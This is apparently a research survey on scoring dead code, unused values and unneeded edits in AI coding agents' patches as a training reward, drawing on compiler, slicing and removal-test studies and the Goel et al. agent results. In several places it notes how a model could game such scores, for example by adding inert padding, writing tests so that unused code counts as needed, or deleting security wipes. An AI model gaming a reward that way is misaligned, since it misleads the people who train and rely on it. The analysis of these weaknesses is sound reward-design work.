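Theodoridis and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Missed Optimizations through the Lens of Dead Code Elimination*, looked for dead code that two leading C compilers, GCC and LLVM, fail to remove. They put a marker in each block of a program, worked out which blocks were dead, and checked which markers were still there after compilation. A marker that survives in a dead block means the compiler failed to prove the block dead. They filed 84 bug reports, and the compilers' developers had confirmed or fixed 62 of them when the paper appeared. LLVM's 2022 announcement of a talk on the work put the total at over a hundred. These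 figures count distinct weaknesses and don't measure the share of dead blocks that survives in ordinary programs.

Some of the failures involve very simple code. In a GCC bug report, Biener (2021) discusses a program with a call inside `if (a)`, where `a` starts at zero and never changes. GCC removed the call at a low optimisation level but kept it at a high one. *Refined Input, Degraded Output* (Theodoridis and Su, 2024) reports 59 cases where giving a compiler extra information about which code is unreachable, or which values variables can take, made its output worse. A reward based on compiled size would therefore partly measure quirks of the compiler.

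### Using a language model as the detector

DCE-LLM uses language models to find dead code. A small model first classifies a whole program as normal, as containing unused code or as containing unreachable code. The system then deletes each line in turn, or hides it if it is a condition, and runs the small model again. If the predicted probability of dead code drops, the system marks the line as suspect. The suspect lines go to a larger model, which Chen and colleagues fine-tuned from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2. This model makes the final decision, explains it and writes a corrected program.

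Chen and colleagues report results as F1 scores, which combine precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

DCE-LLM scored 94.0% on unused code and 96.7% on unreachable code, while GPT-4o scored 41.0% and 64.0%. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models. DCE-LLM wrongly flagged only about 0.3% of the normal programs.

These are good scores, but they depend heavily on the dataset. It has 19,639 Python and Java programs, originally written as answers to programming contests:

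| Kind | Programs | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 12,628 | no dead code found or inserted |
| Unused code | 4,495 | reports from Vulture (Python) and IntelliJ IDEA (Java) |
| Unreachable code | 2,516 | dead blocks that the researchers inserted |

For unused code, the score measures agreement with Vulture and IntelliJ IDEA, which Chen and colleagues assume are always right. DCE-LLM therefore cannot score higher than these tools on this test, and running them directly would be a simpler way to compute a reward.

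The test is more informative for unreachable code, because the researchers kept 30 of the 62 kinds out of training. But they generated the inserted blocks at random, so a block may stand out only because it is unrelated to the code around it. A model's own dead code would usually fit in better, as the guard in block C does. The small model also reads at most 512 tokens (roughly, word fragments), and contest programs have no web framework, plug-ins or callers in other files. DCE-LLM might work well as a detector for short, contest-like training tasks, but there is almost no evidence that it would work on repositories, where the hard cases are.

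### Live code that looks dead

In many projects, something outside the project's own code starts part of it:

| Code | What runs it |
|---|---|
| Web request handlers | the framework, when a matching request arrives |
| Plug-ins | a loader that finds them by file name or in a settings file |
| Classes created by reflection | a lookup by name while the program runs |
| Public functions of a library | other people's programs |
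| Database migrations | a tool that runs each file once, in order |

Some of these cases are easy to handle. Vulture has an option to ignore functions marked as web routes in Flask, a Python web framework, and users can list other live names in a file. But someone has to write these rules for each framework, and a reward that covers thousands of repositories would need many of them.

Reflection is harder to analyse. Rafieian and colleagues give a Java example in which a program stores a class name in a variable and then uses it to create an object. OPAL, one of the three analysers they studied, follows such lookups only when the name is written directly into the call. Otherwise it drops the call without warning, so a user who sees a method with no callers has no reason to doubt the result.

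The same researchers built a system that adds warnings to the analysers at the points where they give up. The warnings covered 74% to 92% of the missed calls in programs that were new to the system. This suggests adding a third answer, "unknown", to the measure and penalising only code marked "unreachable". Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tried this with simpler clues, such as whether a method's name starts with an underscore. Their rule moved 62 of the 113 wrong verdicts in asciinema and 15 of the 19 in Sublist3r to "unknown". It would still penalise 51 live functions in asciinema. It might also leave a lot of dead code unpenalised, but the programs had too few dead functions to check this.

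### Dead code that people keep on purpose

Code that is correctly judged unreachable shouldn't always be deleted. A feature flag, for example, keeps new code switched off, and therefore unreachable, until it is ready. Developers also write defensive branches for cases that should never happen. If a program handles dollars and euros and raises an error for any other currency, the error branch is unreachable until somebody adds a third currency, and it is there to catch the mistake if they forget to handle it.

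Safety checks can look dead for more technical reasons. Lecture slides from the University of Rochester include this code from the Linux kernel, shortened here:

```c
sk = tun->sk;
if (!tun)
    return POLLERR;
```

The first line reads from the address in `tun`, and the second checks whether that address is valid. C's rules let a compiler assume that a program never reads from an invalid address, so GCC treated the check as unnecessary and deleted it. This made the kernel vulnerable to attack. The mistake was the order of the lines, as with block C, and the right fix was to move the check above the read.

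A penalty could exempt branches that only raise an error, which would protect most defensive code. The exemption would also cover many unnecessary checks, but penalizing useful ones seems worse. Feature flags are less of a problem for most training tasks because a model rarely has a reason to add one unless the task mentions it.

### Running the program instead

Another approach is to measure coverage by running the program's tests and recording which lines execute. This avoids the problem of missed calls, since a line that has run is certainly reachable. Vulture's documentation recommends coverage as more reliable than Vulture itself, provided the runs exercise every branch.

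That condition is the difficulty, because coverage shows only that a line did not run in these tests, not that it cannot run. Suppose the tests for the example module use only ordinary prices such as `"$1,234.50"`. Then 27 of the 40 lines run, including the `def` line of `format_cents`. Ten of the other 13 belong to B and C and are dead. The remaining three are the `return 0` lines in block F, which run only on malformed input. Tests with `"$19.9O"`, `"1.2.3"` and an empty string would run all three, and coverage would then match the reachability analysis on every line except the `def` line.

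Real projects rarely have such complete tests. At Munich Re, some error handlers never ran even in two years of recording. Theodoridis and Su could determine which code was dead from a single run, but only because their test programs take no input and behave the same way every time.

Penalising only code that the analysis flags as unreachable and that no test runs is better than relying on either method alone, but it would still penalise live code in a program like asciinema. Joern flagged 123 functions as unreachable, and the project's own integration script ran 86 of them, leaving 37. The researchers' additional runs then executed 27 of those 37, so about three quarters of the functions flagged by both methods were live.

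### Choices that change the score

The same program can get very different scores depending on how someone sets up the measure.

**Entry points.** The example scores 72.5% if `to_cents` is the only entry point. If every public function counts, as is common for libraries, `format_cents` becomes live and the score rises to 37 of 40 lines, or 92.5%. Simple rules for finding entry points also fail quite often. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski used top-level code and functions named `main`, which did not work for two of the five projects in the PyCG benchmark. One declared its starting point in a settings file, and the other started from a script without the usual `.py` ending. For training, the task should specify the entry points before the model writes anything. The model's own tests should not count as entry points, because a single test of `format_cents` would make that function live.

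The score depends on the unit counted. The example scores 50% when we count functions, since one of its two functions is reachable, but this count leaves out block C. Counting lines gives more detail, but the result depends on layout, so a model could raise its score by spreading a live call over ten lines. Counting statements avoids most of this.

**Whole repository or only the change.** Adding the example module to a repository with 10,000 live lines would give a ratio of 99.9%, which is too close to 100% to be a useful signal. Scoring only the new lines fixes that, but the analysis must still read the whole repository because old code may call new functions. It should also detect when a change removes the last call to an old function and leaves it dead. The simplest way to cover both cases is to run the analysis before and after the change and count the unreachable statements that weren't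 already dead.

For a training reward, a count of newly unreachable statements is a better choice than the reachable-code ratio, because adding live code raises the ratio even when it serves no purpose. Without blocks E and F, the example would have 25 lines, 14 of them reachable, and would score 56%. Adding those 15 lines of inert and unrequested code raises the score to 72.5%, while the number of unreachable lines stays at 11. A count does penalize long tasks more than short ones, since they give a model more chances to leave unreachable code behind, but dividing by a fixed number for each task, such as the length of a reference solution, would correct for that.

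## Checking that computed values are used

All four lines of block D run, so they don't lower the reachable-code ratio, but they don't affect what `to_cents` returns. A tool has to follow values as well as calls to catch code like this. An obvious score is the share of computed values that affect an output. We can call this "data-flow completeness", though that is a working definition and not an established metric. Measuring it relies on old techniques that compiler writers and testing researchers understand well.

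### Definitions and uses

The basic unit is the definition-use pair. Rapps and Weyuker (1985) used these pairs to choose tests in *Selecting Software Test Data Using Data Flow Information*. A definition is a place where a variable gets a value, and a use is a place where the program reads that variable. The two form a pair if the program can get from the definition to the use without overwriting the variable. In the example module, `amount = Decimal(text)` pairs with the next line, which rounds `amount`. It doesn't pair with `cents = amount * 100`, because by then the rounded value has replaced the original.

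Rapps and Weyuker separate uses in calculations and outputs (c-uses) from uses in conditions (p-uses), such as `if dots > 1`. In block F, `dots` never enters the price, so a measure that counted only c-uses would treat it as wasted. The same measure would treat every counter used only to make decisions as wasted, so a sensible measure has to count both kinds of use.

A definition that cannot reach any use forms no definition-use pair. Rapps and Weyuker recommended checking the program for an error at that point, an idea Xie and Engler later tested on Linux. Rapps and Weyuker's main proposal, however, was that a good set of tests should run the program from definitions to their uses, because there is no reason to believe a result is right if nothing has ever used it.

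This kind of test coverage would be a poor measure of waste. `label` forms no pair, so it cannot lower the coverage, and a test with one ordinary price exercises every other pair in block D. The tests would therefore cover 100% of the pairs in four useless lines.

### Working backwards through block D

Compilers find dead stores with live-variable analysis. A variable is live at some point in a program if the program may still read its current value. The analysis starts at the end of a function and moves up one line at a time, applying the same rule at each line:

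$$\text{live before} = (\text{live after} \setminus \text{written}) \cup \text{read}$$

An assignment is a dead store if its variable is not live just after it. The table starts at `return int(cents)` and works backward through block D. It omits names that come from outside the function, such as `Decimal`.

| Line | Live after it (ordinary) | Live after it (strong) |
|---|---|---|
| `return int(cents)` | nothing | nothing |
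| `cents = amount * 100` | `cents` | `cents` |
| `label = f"{total} with tax"` | `amount` | `amount` |
| `total = amount + tax` | `amount`, `total` | `amount` |
| `tax = amount * tax_rate` | `amount`, `tax` | `amount` |
| `tax_rate = Decimal("0.20")` | `amount`, `tax_rate` | `amount` |

The ordinary pass finds only `label` in its first round and, like Vulture, needs four rounds to clear the block, because it treats the values each dead line reads as live. Strong liveness ignores whatever a dead line reads, so `total`, `tax` and `tax_rate` are also not live when the pass reaches them, and one pass finds all four.

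Strong liveness can also find waste that repeated deletion never would. Suppose the model had written a counter that nothing else reads:

```python
count = 0
for char in text:
    count += 1
```

Each trip round the loop reads the value from the previous trip, so the ordinary analysis always considers `count` live and has nothing to delete first. The strong version sees that the only reader is the counter itself. (Loops like this one do need several passes, until the live sets stop changing.)

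### From slices to a score

Liveness works on assignments, but a score for a whole program also has to cover conditions and loops, which program slicing does. Mark Weiser introduced slicing in 1979, basing it on how programmers debug by ignoring every line that cannot have affected the wrong value. *Program Slicing*, by Binkley and Gallagher, describes a slice as the statements that might affect a given variable at a given statement. To compute a slice, a tool works backwards from that statement, adding the lines that supplied each value and the conditions that decided whether those lines ran.

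Taking a slice for every output and combining them gives the lines that might matter to somebody outside the program. Green, Lane and colleagues (2009), in *An Introduction to Slice-Based Cohesion and Coupling Metrics*, quote a remark from 1989 by two other researchers, Ott and Thuss, that these slices together cover a whole module unless it contains unused or "dead" code. Turning that remark into a fraction gives the measure:

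$$\text{Data-flow completeness} = \frac{\text{reachable lines in at least one output's slice}}{\text{reachable lines}}$$

In the example module, the outputs are the values of the four `return` statements that can run. Their slices contain all of blocks A, E and F and none of block D, which amounts to 25 of the 29 reachable lines, or 86%. Lines are only a rough proxy for values. Counting only reachable assignments gives 11 of 15, or 73%. This share is lower because the count excludes conditions and returns, while block D contains only assignments.

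Block E leaves the text unchanged, but it passes because `text = "".join(kept)` reads `kept` and the conversion then reads `text`. The analysis only checks whether a later line may read a value, not whether the value differs from what would have been there otherwise. Block F passes because its conditions decide whether the function returns zero or a price. It affects the output more than most of block A does, and even a perfectly precise analysis would count it as used. In the set of lines behind the 86% figure, 15 of the 25 that pass are therefore still padding.

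### Cohesion, which uses the same slices

Researchers have mostly used slices to measure cohesion, which is how closely the parts of a function belong together. One common metric, tightness, is the share of a function's lines that appear in every output's slice. Another, coverage, is the average slice length divided by the function's length. (This has nothing to do with test coverage.)

For a function with a single output, tightness and coverage both equal data-flow completeness, but with several outputs they can differ from it. Green and colleagues work through a 20-line function that calculates five results. Its tightness is 0.05 and its coverage 0.30, because each result uses only a few of the lines. But each of the 20 lines appears in at least one of the five slices, so its data-flow completeness is 100%. A reward based on tightness would penalise this function for calculating five results,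 even though all of its code is used.

The largest study of these metrics is Meyers and Binkley's *An empirical study of slice-based cohesion and coupling metrics* (2007). According to Green and colleagues, they computed typical values for 63 programs and followed two programs over time. They concluded that the metrics track code quality and are not just a proxy for code length. If that held up, it would be encouraging for other slice-based methods.

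It is less clear whether the slice-based cohesion results hold up. *Program slicing based cohesion measurement* reports a replication whose results were "very different" from the originals, and presents this as a sign of how easily inconsistencies get into the collection and analysis of such data. *A theoretical and empirical analysis of three slice-based metrics for cohesion* covers about 9,000 functions from versions of Barcode, one of the programs that Meyers and Binkley had used. Two of its metrics correlated almost perfectly, and both depended strongly on how many slices a function had, which depends on what the researcher decides to call an output.

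### Whether following values finds faults

More evidence exists on definition-use pairs, though it concerns tests and not waste. Hutchins, Foster and colleagues planted 130 faults in seven C programs of 141 to 512 lines for *Experiments on the Effectiveness of Dataflow- and Controlflow-Based Test Adequacy Criteria* (1994). For each faulty version, they built thousands of test sets, some aimed at covering definition-use pairs and others at covering branches, and checked which ones caught the fault.

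For the 106 faults that were not too hard for any of the methods, test sets that covered 99% to 100% of pairs caught the fault 51% of the time, compared with 46% for branches. But the sets for pairs were also larger, averaging 17.4 tests compared with 12.6. Covering pairs did clearly better on 31 faults and covering branches on 25, and Hutchins and colleagues concluded that there was no clear winner.

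In *Using Mutation Analysis for Assessing and Comparing Testing Coverage Criteria*, Andrews, Briand and colleagues later took test-suite size into account. They took an industrial program of more than 5,000 lines and made hundreds of copies, each with one small artificial fault. At equal size, suites built to cover c-uses or p-uses found about as many faults as suites built to cover branches or plain blocks of code. Higher coverage of any type did help, beyond the effect of having more tests. These results may not settle the question, since Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argue in *Revisiting the relationship between fault detection, test adequacy criteria, and test set size* that there is "substantial confusion" about whether and how to control for size.

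Hemmati (2015) found more support for data flow criteria in *How Effective Are Code Coverage Criteria?* He used tests that developers had written to expose faults in five open-source projects. Covering definition-use pairs could detect 79% of the faults that the branch-like criteria missed. About 15% of all faults went undetected by every criterion, mostly because the program lacked logic it should have had, which analysing existing values will not find.

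So tracking how values are used probably reveals some things that tracking branches does not. None of these experiments tested whether programs with more unused values are worse, which someone would want to know before adding data-flow completeness to a reward.

### CodeBLEU's data-flow match

A better-known data-flow score for model-written code measures something else entirely. *CodeBLEU* (2020) is a metric that compares a program with a reference solution. It adds up four parts: two for matching text, one for matching syntax and one for matching data flow. *Out of the BLEU* (2022) gives the last part as

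$$\text{Match}_{df} = \frac{\text{reference data flows that the candidate matches}}{\text{all data flows in the reference}}$$

This formula does not count the candidate's extra flows, so a program that contains every flow in the reference scores 1, however many unused values it also computes. Extra variables can lower the score by accident, because CodeBLEU renames variables in order of appearance and a new one near the top shifts all the later numbers. But a useful variable would have the same effect. A code metric labelled "data flow" may therefore measure similarity to a reference rather than whether computed values are used.

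### What counts as an output

Data-flow completeness depends heavily on which values count as outputs. Green and colleagues compared eleven papers on slicing and found seven different definitions of output. Each was some combination of a function's return value, the global variables it changes, the arguments it changes, and whatever it prints or writes to a file. Meyers and Binkley left out printed values in practice, though they had given them as examples in earlier papers, probably because the slicing tool made the other outputs easier to extract.

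Counting only the return value as output is enough for `to_cents`, but it would give a score near zero to a command-line program that prints its answer. Scoring each function separately causes a similar problem. In Green and colleagues' worked example, `main` has six lines and no output variables, so it would score 0 out of 6 although the program cannot start without it. The slices have to follow calls between functions, and the task should specify the outputs in the same way as the entry points.

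Logging is awkward to handle. If a log message counts as an output, any unused value can pass the check by being logged. If it doesn't, the check flags messages that people need for debugging. A reasonable compromise is not to count log calls as unused code, but to start slices from them only if the task asked for logging. A calculation used only in an unrequested log message would then still count as unused.

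### Side effects, errors and shared data

As with `getName` in MITRE's example, a dead store may contain a call that the program needs for some other reason. The analysis should treat a call as needed unless it can establish that the call only returns a value, which can be hard even for arithmetic. Python's decimal module keeps a flag that records whether any calculation has lost digits to rounding, and the tax calculation in block D could set it for a 28-digit price. Strictly speaking, D therefore has a side effect, but nobody would keep it for that reason.

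Errors cause two problems. The first is that `number = int(text)` may be there only to stop the program when the text is not a number, in which case the value is unused but the line does a job. The second is that an error can send the program to a place the analysis did not expect:

```python
step = "reading"
try:
    amount = Decimal(text)
    step = "rounding"
    amount = amount.quantize(CENT)
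except InvalidOperation:
    return f"failed while {step}"
```

If `Decimal(text)` fails, the last line reads the first value of `step`. A tool that doesn't account for errors would classify that value as a dead store, because when the call succeeds, `"rounding"` overwrites it before anything reads it.

Aliasing, where two names refer to the same data, is another difficulty. In block E, `kept.append(char)` changes `kept` without assigning to it, so a tool that looked only for assignments would miss the change. If another variable referred to the same list, the tool would have to detect that the line changes that variable's data too. Hutchins and colleagues' tool tracked C pointers in this way. This greatly increased the number of definition-use pairs, and it was hard to tell which could actually occur.

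The safe approach is to assume that two names may refer to the same data unless the tool can rule it out, although this lets some real waste through. *Thin Slicing* (2007) notes that slices often fill up with the inner workings of data structures. Similarly, suppose the model had stored its results in a dictionary, with entries for `"tax"`, `"total"` and `"cents"`, and returned only `result["cents"]`. A tool that treats the dictionary as one variable would count every entry as used, so block D would pass. For a penalty, missing some waste is still better than flagging code that is needed, as it is with reachability.

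### Stores that only look dead

Some code writes values that nobody should ever read. In C, a program that has finished with a password often overwrites it with zeros before giving the memory back:

```c
memset(password, 0, PASSWORD_SIZE);
free(password);
```

If an attacker later finds a way to read the program's memory, the password will be gone. But the program never reads those zeros, so by the rules of data flow the first line is a dead store. Compilers are allowed to delete it and do so in practice.

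Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues (2017), in *Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful*, examined eleven well-known security projects that had each written a function to stop the compiler from deleting memory wipes. Four used a method that could fail, and another four had a sound method but did not use it everywhere. Only Bitcoin, OpenSSH and OpenSSL used a sound method consistently. When the researchers compiled the projects with a compiler modified to report its deletions, it removed 51 wipes, 32 of which they judged to involve sensitive data. An attacker would need a second flaw to exploit any of these deletions.

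Programmers have worked around the problem by making the wipe look useful. Older versions of OpenSSL filled the memory with changing values and fed the result into a global variable, so that the compiler could not easily detect that the work served no purpose. This was slow but effective in practice, and it shows that a few lines of code can hide a dead store from a data-flow analysis.

A penalty on dead stores would push a model to leave out the wipe, and ordinary tests would still pass because the program behaves the same either way. An exact exemption for wipes isn't possible. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) proved that checking whether a compiler removed dead stores correctly is fairly easy, but checking whether the removal leaks new information is undecidable in general. An approximate exemption is practical. Yang and colleagues built a compiler that keeps any store that might be a wipe, with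 almost no loss of speed, and the penalty could skip the same stores.

The warning about a plain `memset` is still useful, because the compiler may well remove the line. The right fix is to replace it with a function that guarantees the wipe, such as `explicit_bzero` on OpenBSD. But deleting the line would lower the count just as much, as with the misplaced guard in block C. This matters mostly for C and C++ code that handles secrets, and much less for typical Python training tasks.

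### What it adds to reachability, and the cost

In the example module, reachability analysis finds 11 of the 15 dead lines, and the data-flow check adds the remaining four, in block D. The data-flow check flags none of the other 25 lines. A test run cannot identify these four as dead, because they execute every time someone converts a valid price.

Checking within a single function takes little computation, and compilers routinely do it. Following values between functions takes more and requires a call graph, which has gaps in Python and JavaScript. The check should probably start with assignments to local variables where the right-hand side is plain arithmetic or a call known to be harmless. That would catch all of block D and avoid most of the hard cases above, but it would miss waste that passes through objects, dictionaries or several functions.

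As with reachability, counting dead stores is safer than using a ratio. Adding blocks E and F raises the module's data-flow completeness from 71% to 86%, but the module still has four dead stores.

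## Removing code to see whether it was needed

Reachability and data-flow analysis together find the 15 dead lines in the example module, but they miss the 15 lines of inert code and unrequested behaviour. A removal test, which deletes a piece of code and reruns the tests, can find those as well. If the tests still pass, the program probably didn't need that piece. The result depends on the tests, because the same code can count as padding under one set and as an essential feature under another.

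### The test and its score

1. Start with a patch that passes its tests.
2. Split it into units, which are blocks of changed lines that someone can undo separately.
3. Undo one unit, leave the rest in place and rerun the tests.
4. If a test fails, the unit was needed. If not, it was unneeded. Restore it and try the next one.

The share of units that turn out to be needed is what Goel and colleagues call necessity precision:

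$$\text{Necessity precision} = \frac{\text{units whose removal makes a test fail}}{\text{all units in the patch}}$$

The six blocks of the example module can serve as units. The result then depends on the tests:

| Tests | Needed blocks | Needed lines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prices only | A | 10 of 40 |
| The same, plus one that expects zero for `"$19.9O"` | A, F | 20 of 40 |
| The same, plus one that calls `format_cents` | A, B, F | 28 of 40 |

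If the person who set the task wanted zero for malformed prices, the second row correctly counts block F as needed. If the model wrote that test itself, F is still unrequested behaviour and counts as needed only because of the test. A model could also make its unused helper count as needed by writing a test for it, as the last row shows.

Larger units also make padding harder to detect. F contains three separate checks, and the test with `"$19.9O"` depends only on the six-line loop. If each check were its own unit, 16 lines would count as needed instead of 20. Goel and colleagues treat a new file as one unit, so the module would score 100% if it arrived in its own file, because deleting the whole file would certainly break something.

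### Delta debugging and groups of lines

The removal test descends from delta debugging, a method for finding which of many changes broke a program. *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999) used it to find a single faulty change among 178,000 changed lines of GDB, a widely used debugger, within a few hours. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) described how to shrink an input that makes a program fail by deleting as much as possible while the program keeps failing. In one case, the method cut 896 lines of HTML that crashed the Mozilla browser down to one line. The removal test applies the same search to a patch, deleting as much as possible while the tests keep passing.

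Finding the smallest possible version would mean trying every combination of pieces, and 40 lines have about a trillion combinations. Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* therefore settles for a "1-minimal" result, in which no single piece can be removed. A patch has a necessity precision of 1 exactly when it is 1-minimal. The algorithm starts by cutting the input in half and testing each half alone. If neither half is enough, it cuts the input into smaller parts and tests both each part and the input without that part. It can therefore discard a large chunk with one test, and it tries single lines only near the end.

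Starting with single lines can get stuck. In block E, the `if` line and the `join` line can each go without changing the result. That leaves three lines:

```python
kept = []
for char in text:
        kept.append(char)
```

Without the first line the program crashes, and without either of the others it isn't valid Python. All three can still be removed together, but a test that removes only one piece at a time would count each of them as needed.

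The opposite mistake is also possible. If the three `replace` lines in block A were a separate unit, deleting that unit and block E one at a time would make each look unneeded, but deleting both would leave the dollar sign in the text. The usual remedy is to make each successful deletion permanent before trying the next, but the order of deletion then determines which copy survives.

This second mistake seems rare in practice. When Goel and colleagues deleted every unit that a stricter version of their test had marked as unneeded, all at once, 99.8% of the patches still passed. That result doesn't show how many groups of unneeded units the test missed because the units could only be deleted together.

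### How much unneeded code agents leave

Goel and colleagues at Microsoft applied the removal test to 7,660 successful solutions by 18 models, all run through GitHub's Copilot CLI agent. Of these, 6,728 were for SWE-bench Verified and 932 were for DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages. They also graded the human developers' patches the same way, which matters because people also write code that the tests don't cover.

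On SWE-bench Verified, the median model in the Microsoft study changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, but most of the extra edits were tests (61%) or documentation (13%), and only 21% were code. Counting code alone, the median model changed 0.86 times as many lines as the developer. On DeepSWE, where most tasks are feature requests, code made up 58% of the extra edits. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) also found large patches from 28 older repair systems, whose median patch was 122% larger than the developer's.

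On SWE-bench Verified, the average necessity precision for code was 0.887 for agents and 0.864 for developers. Eleven models left significantly less unneeded code than developers, four showed no clear difference, and three left more. On DeepSWE, the averages were 0.797 for agents and 0.785 for developers.

An average of 0.887 means that, on average, about 11% of a patch's code units were unneeded. Across all patches combined, about 26% of code units were unneeded (3,987 of roughly 15,200). The two figures differ because the average gives every patch equal weight, and more than half the patches had only one code unit. Such a patch always scores 1, since undoing its only code unit restores the original bug. For example, if one patch has one needed unit and another has eight units of which four are unneeded, the average unneeded share is 25%, but four of the nine units (44%) are unneeded. For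 developers, the unneeded share was 14% when averaged per patch and 33% overall. The agents had a lower unneeded share on both measures, but comparing their 26% with the developers' 14% would mix the two.

### A stronger check reverses the comparison

A third of the developers' code units can't plausibly have been padding, so the tests must have missed a lot. Goel and colleagues tried fresh inputs on the units judged unneeded, which gives an idea of how much. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote these inputs as small scripts that call the affected code. In a stricter grading based on them, a unit also counts as needed if removing it takes away behaviour that the developer's fix has.

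| What counts as needed | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Removing it makes a test fail | 0.887 | 0.864 |
| The same, or it behaves as the developer's fix does | 0.925 | 0.970 |
| The same, or it changes behaviour in any way | 0.978 | 0.970 |

The agents are 2.3 points ahead in the first row, 4.5 points behind in the middle row, and slightly ahead in the last. But the middle row somewhat favours the developers, because their fix is the standard. Any developer unit that changes behaviour therefore counts as needed, while an agent's unit has to match the developer's choices. An agent that handled an edge case sensibly but differently would score lower.

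The last row measures almost only inert code, and agents do about as well on it as developers. Together, the rows suggest that agents don't leave more inert code than people do, but do add more behaviour that the developer did not think necessary.

No human has yet checked whether reviewers would want the flagged units removed. Goel and colleagues found that about 43% of the flagged units lay outside every function that the developer had changed, compared with 18% of all the agents' code units. A unit's size predicted whether it lay outside those functions no better than chance. This is reasonable evidence that the removal test finds something real, though most flagged units were in functions that the developer had also changed.

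### What this means for a dead-code penalty

On the fresh inputs, 89% of the agents' unneeded units changed the program's behaviour. The other 11% were inert, mostly redundant guards and duplicate checks. These inert units, which would include most dead code, make up less than 3% of all the agents' code units. A penalty on dead code would therefore leave most of the unneeded code in place, even if it worked perfectly.

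The true amount of dead code could be somewhat larger, partly because a script may call an unused helper. The removal test also judges whole units, so it misses a dead line inside a needed one. It would have missed blocks C and D, for example, if the model had written `to_cents` as a single unit. The split also depends partly on which model writes the scripts. On 388 units that two models checked, Claude Opus 5.5 found a change in behaviour for 81% and GPT-6.1 Sol for 89%. Even if the inert share were twice as large, most of the excess would still be live code.

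A penalty on every unit that fails the removal test would catch the unrequested behaviour, but it would also penalise good code that the tests didn't cover, which was over a third of the units checked on fresh inputs. The problem is worse on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, where the developers' own patches had a necessity precision of only about 0.5. A model trained against this score would learn to skip anything it didn't expect a test to check, including proper error handling.

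The removal test also takes a lot of computation. It requires roughly one run of the tests for each unit, whereas a static analyser requires none. Patches in the Microsoft study averaged about 4.5 units on SWE-bench Verified and 28 on DeepSWE.

### Differences between models

The models varied widely, as these examples show:

| Model | Solved, SWE-bench Verified | Necessity precision | Solved, DeepSWE | Necessity precision |
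|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 0.900 | 67.3% | 0.790 |
| Kimi K3 | 88.4% | 0.897 | 66.4% | 0.822 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.0% | 0.912 | 49.6% | 0.866 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 84.4% | 0.889 | 67.3% | 0.749 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% | 0.765 | 65.5% | 0.748 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.4% | 0.789 | 68.1% | 0.730 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 76.4% | 0.929 | 56.6% | 0.821 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.0% | 0.946 | 21.2% | 0.798 |

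The three models that did worse than developers on SWE-bench Verified were all from the Gemini Flash family (3.6, 3.7 and 3.8). They still did worse when the comparison used only tasks that every model had solved, so differences in which tasks each model solved don't explain the result.

The rank correlation (on a scale from −1 to 1) between solving tasks and necessity precision was only −0.10 on SWE-bench Verified. On DeepSWE it was −0.59, so the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. This could be partly because they solved harder tasks, but adjusting for the mix of tasks only weakened the correlation to −0.52. Handling more cases than necessary may help when the hidden tests are demanding, in which case a penalty on excess code could reduce the number of correct solutions. We can't tell from 17 models whether that is the cause.

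Goel and colleagues ran three models on the same tasks in both Copilot CLI and Claude Code, and changing the agent program changed necessity precision by only −0.010 to +0.016. This suggests that the amount of unneeded code depends mainly on the model, so training might change it.

### Removing the excess afterwards

A cheaper option is to leave the model alone and clean up its patches. The benchmark's hidden tests aren't available in real use, so Goel and colleagues tried methods that don't rely on them. In a self-audit, the model sees its own finished patch, has to justify each change and drops those it can't justify. (Sometimes a closely related model did the audit.) In pruning, a program undoes each unit in turn and leaves it out if the available tests still pass. They scored both against the stricter standard:

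| Method | Unneeded units found (recall) | Removed units that were unneeded (precision) | Patches that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 35.5% | 65.7% | 98.2% |
| Pruning with the agent's own tests | 66.5% | 39.6% | 86.6% |
| Pruning with those and the project's existing tests | 67.3% | 46.3% | 89.1% |

Pruning finds almost twice as much unneeded code, but more than half of what it removes was needed. The final column also makes pruning look safer than it is. The researchers could try it on only 2,495 patches, mostly because the others had no test command that they could rerun separately. Of the patches they tried, 1,468 had a single code unit, which the program never removes. All the breakages must therefore be among the other 1,027, about a quarter of which stopped working.

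The self-audit is safer, but it leaves about two thirds of the unneeded code in place. What it removes is at least selective. Among units the tests had marked as unneeded, models dropped 40.5% of those with unrequested behaviour and only 14.7% of those that matched the developer's fix. So models can sometimes identify their own unrequested code when asked.

An agent's own tests also keep some unneeded code from being removed, because they check what the agent decided to build rather than what the user asked for. In a simulation over nearly all the SWE-bench Verified patches, 23% of the unneeded units survived because one of the agent's tests depended on them. The tests are still useful, since they also caught many small bugs that the researchers planted.

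### TRIM

Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues (2026), in *TRIM*, developed a more elaborate pruning method. They define "CodeSlop" as the difference in length between an agent's patch and the shortest working patch that one can get by deleting parts of it:

$$\text{CodeSlop} = \text{length of the patch} - \text{length of its shortest working version}$$

This is nearly the same idea as Goel and colleagues' unneeded code, except that it counts lines and allows for groups that can only go together. Nobody can compute the shortest version for a large patch, so TRIM approximates it using the record of the agent's work. Agents usually edit some code, run the tests, edit again and so on. TRIM treats the edits between two test runs as one attempt and searches in three rounds:

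1. Try removing whole attempts, starting with the latest.
2. Try removing all the remaining edits to each file.
3. Try removing each remaining edit.

The method accepts a removal if the patch gets shorter and still passes the tests. The version that guarantees a 1-minimal set of edits repeats each round until it can remove nothing more.

In one example, an agent changed 21 lines over three attempts to fix a memory leak in the Linux kernel. TRIM removed the first two attempts and then two of the three edits in the last one. The three lines that remained were the same as the human fix.

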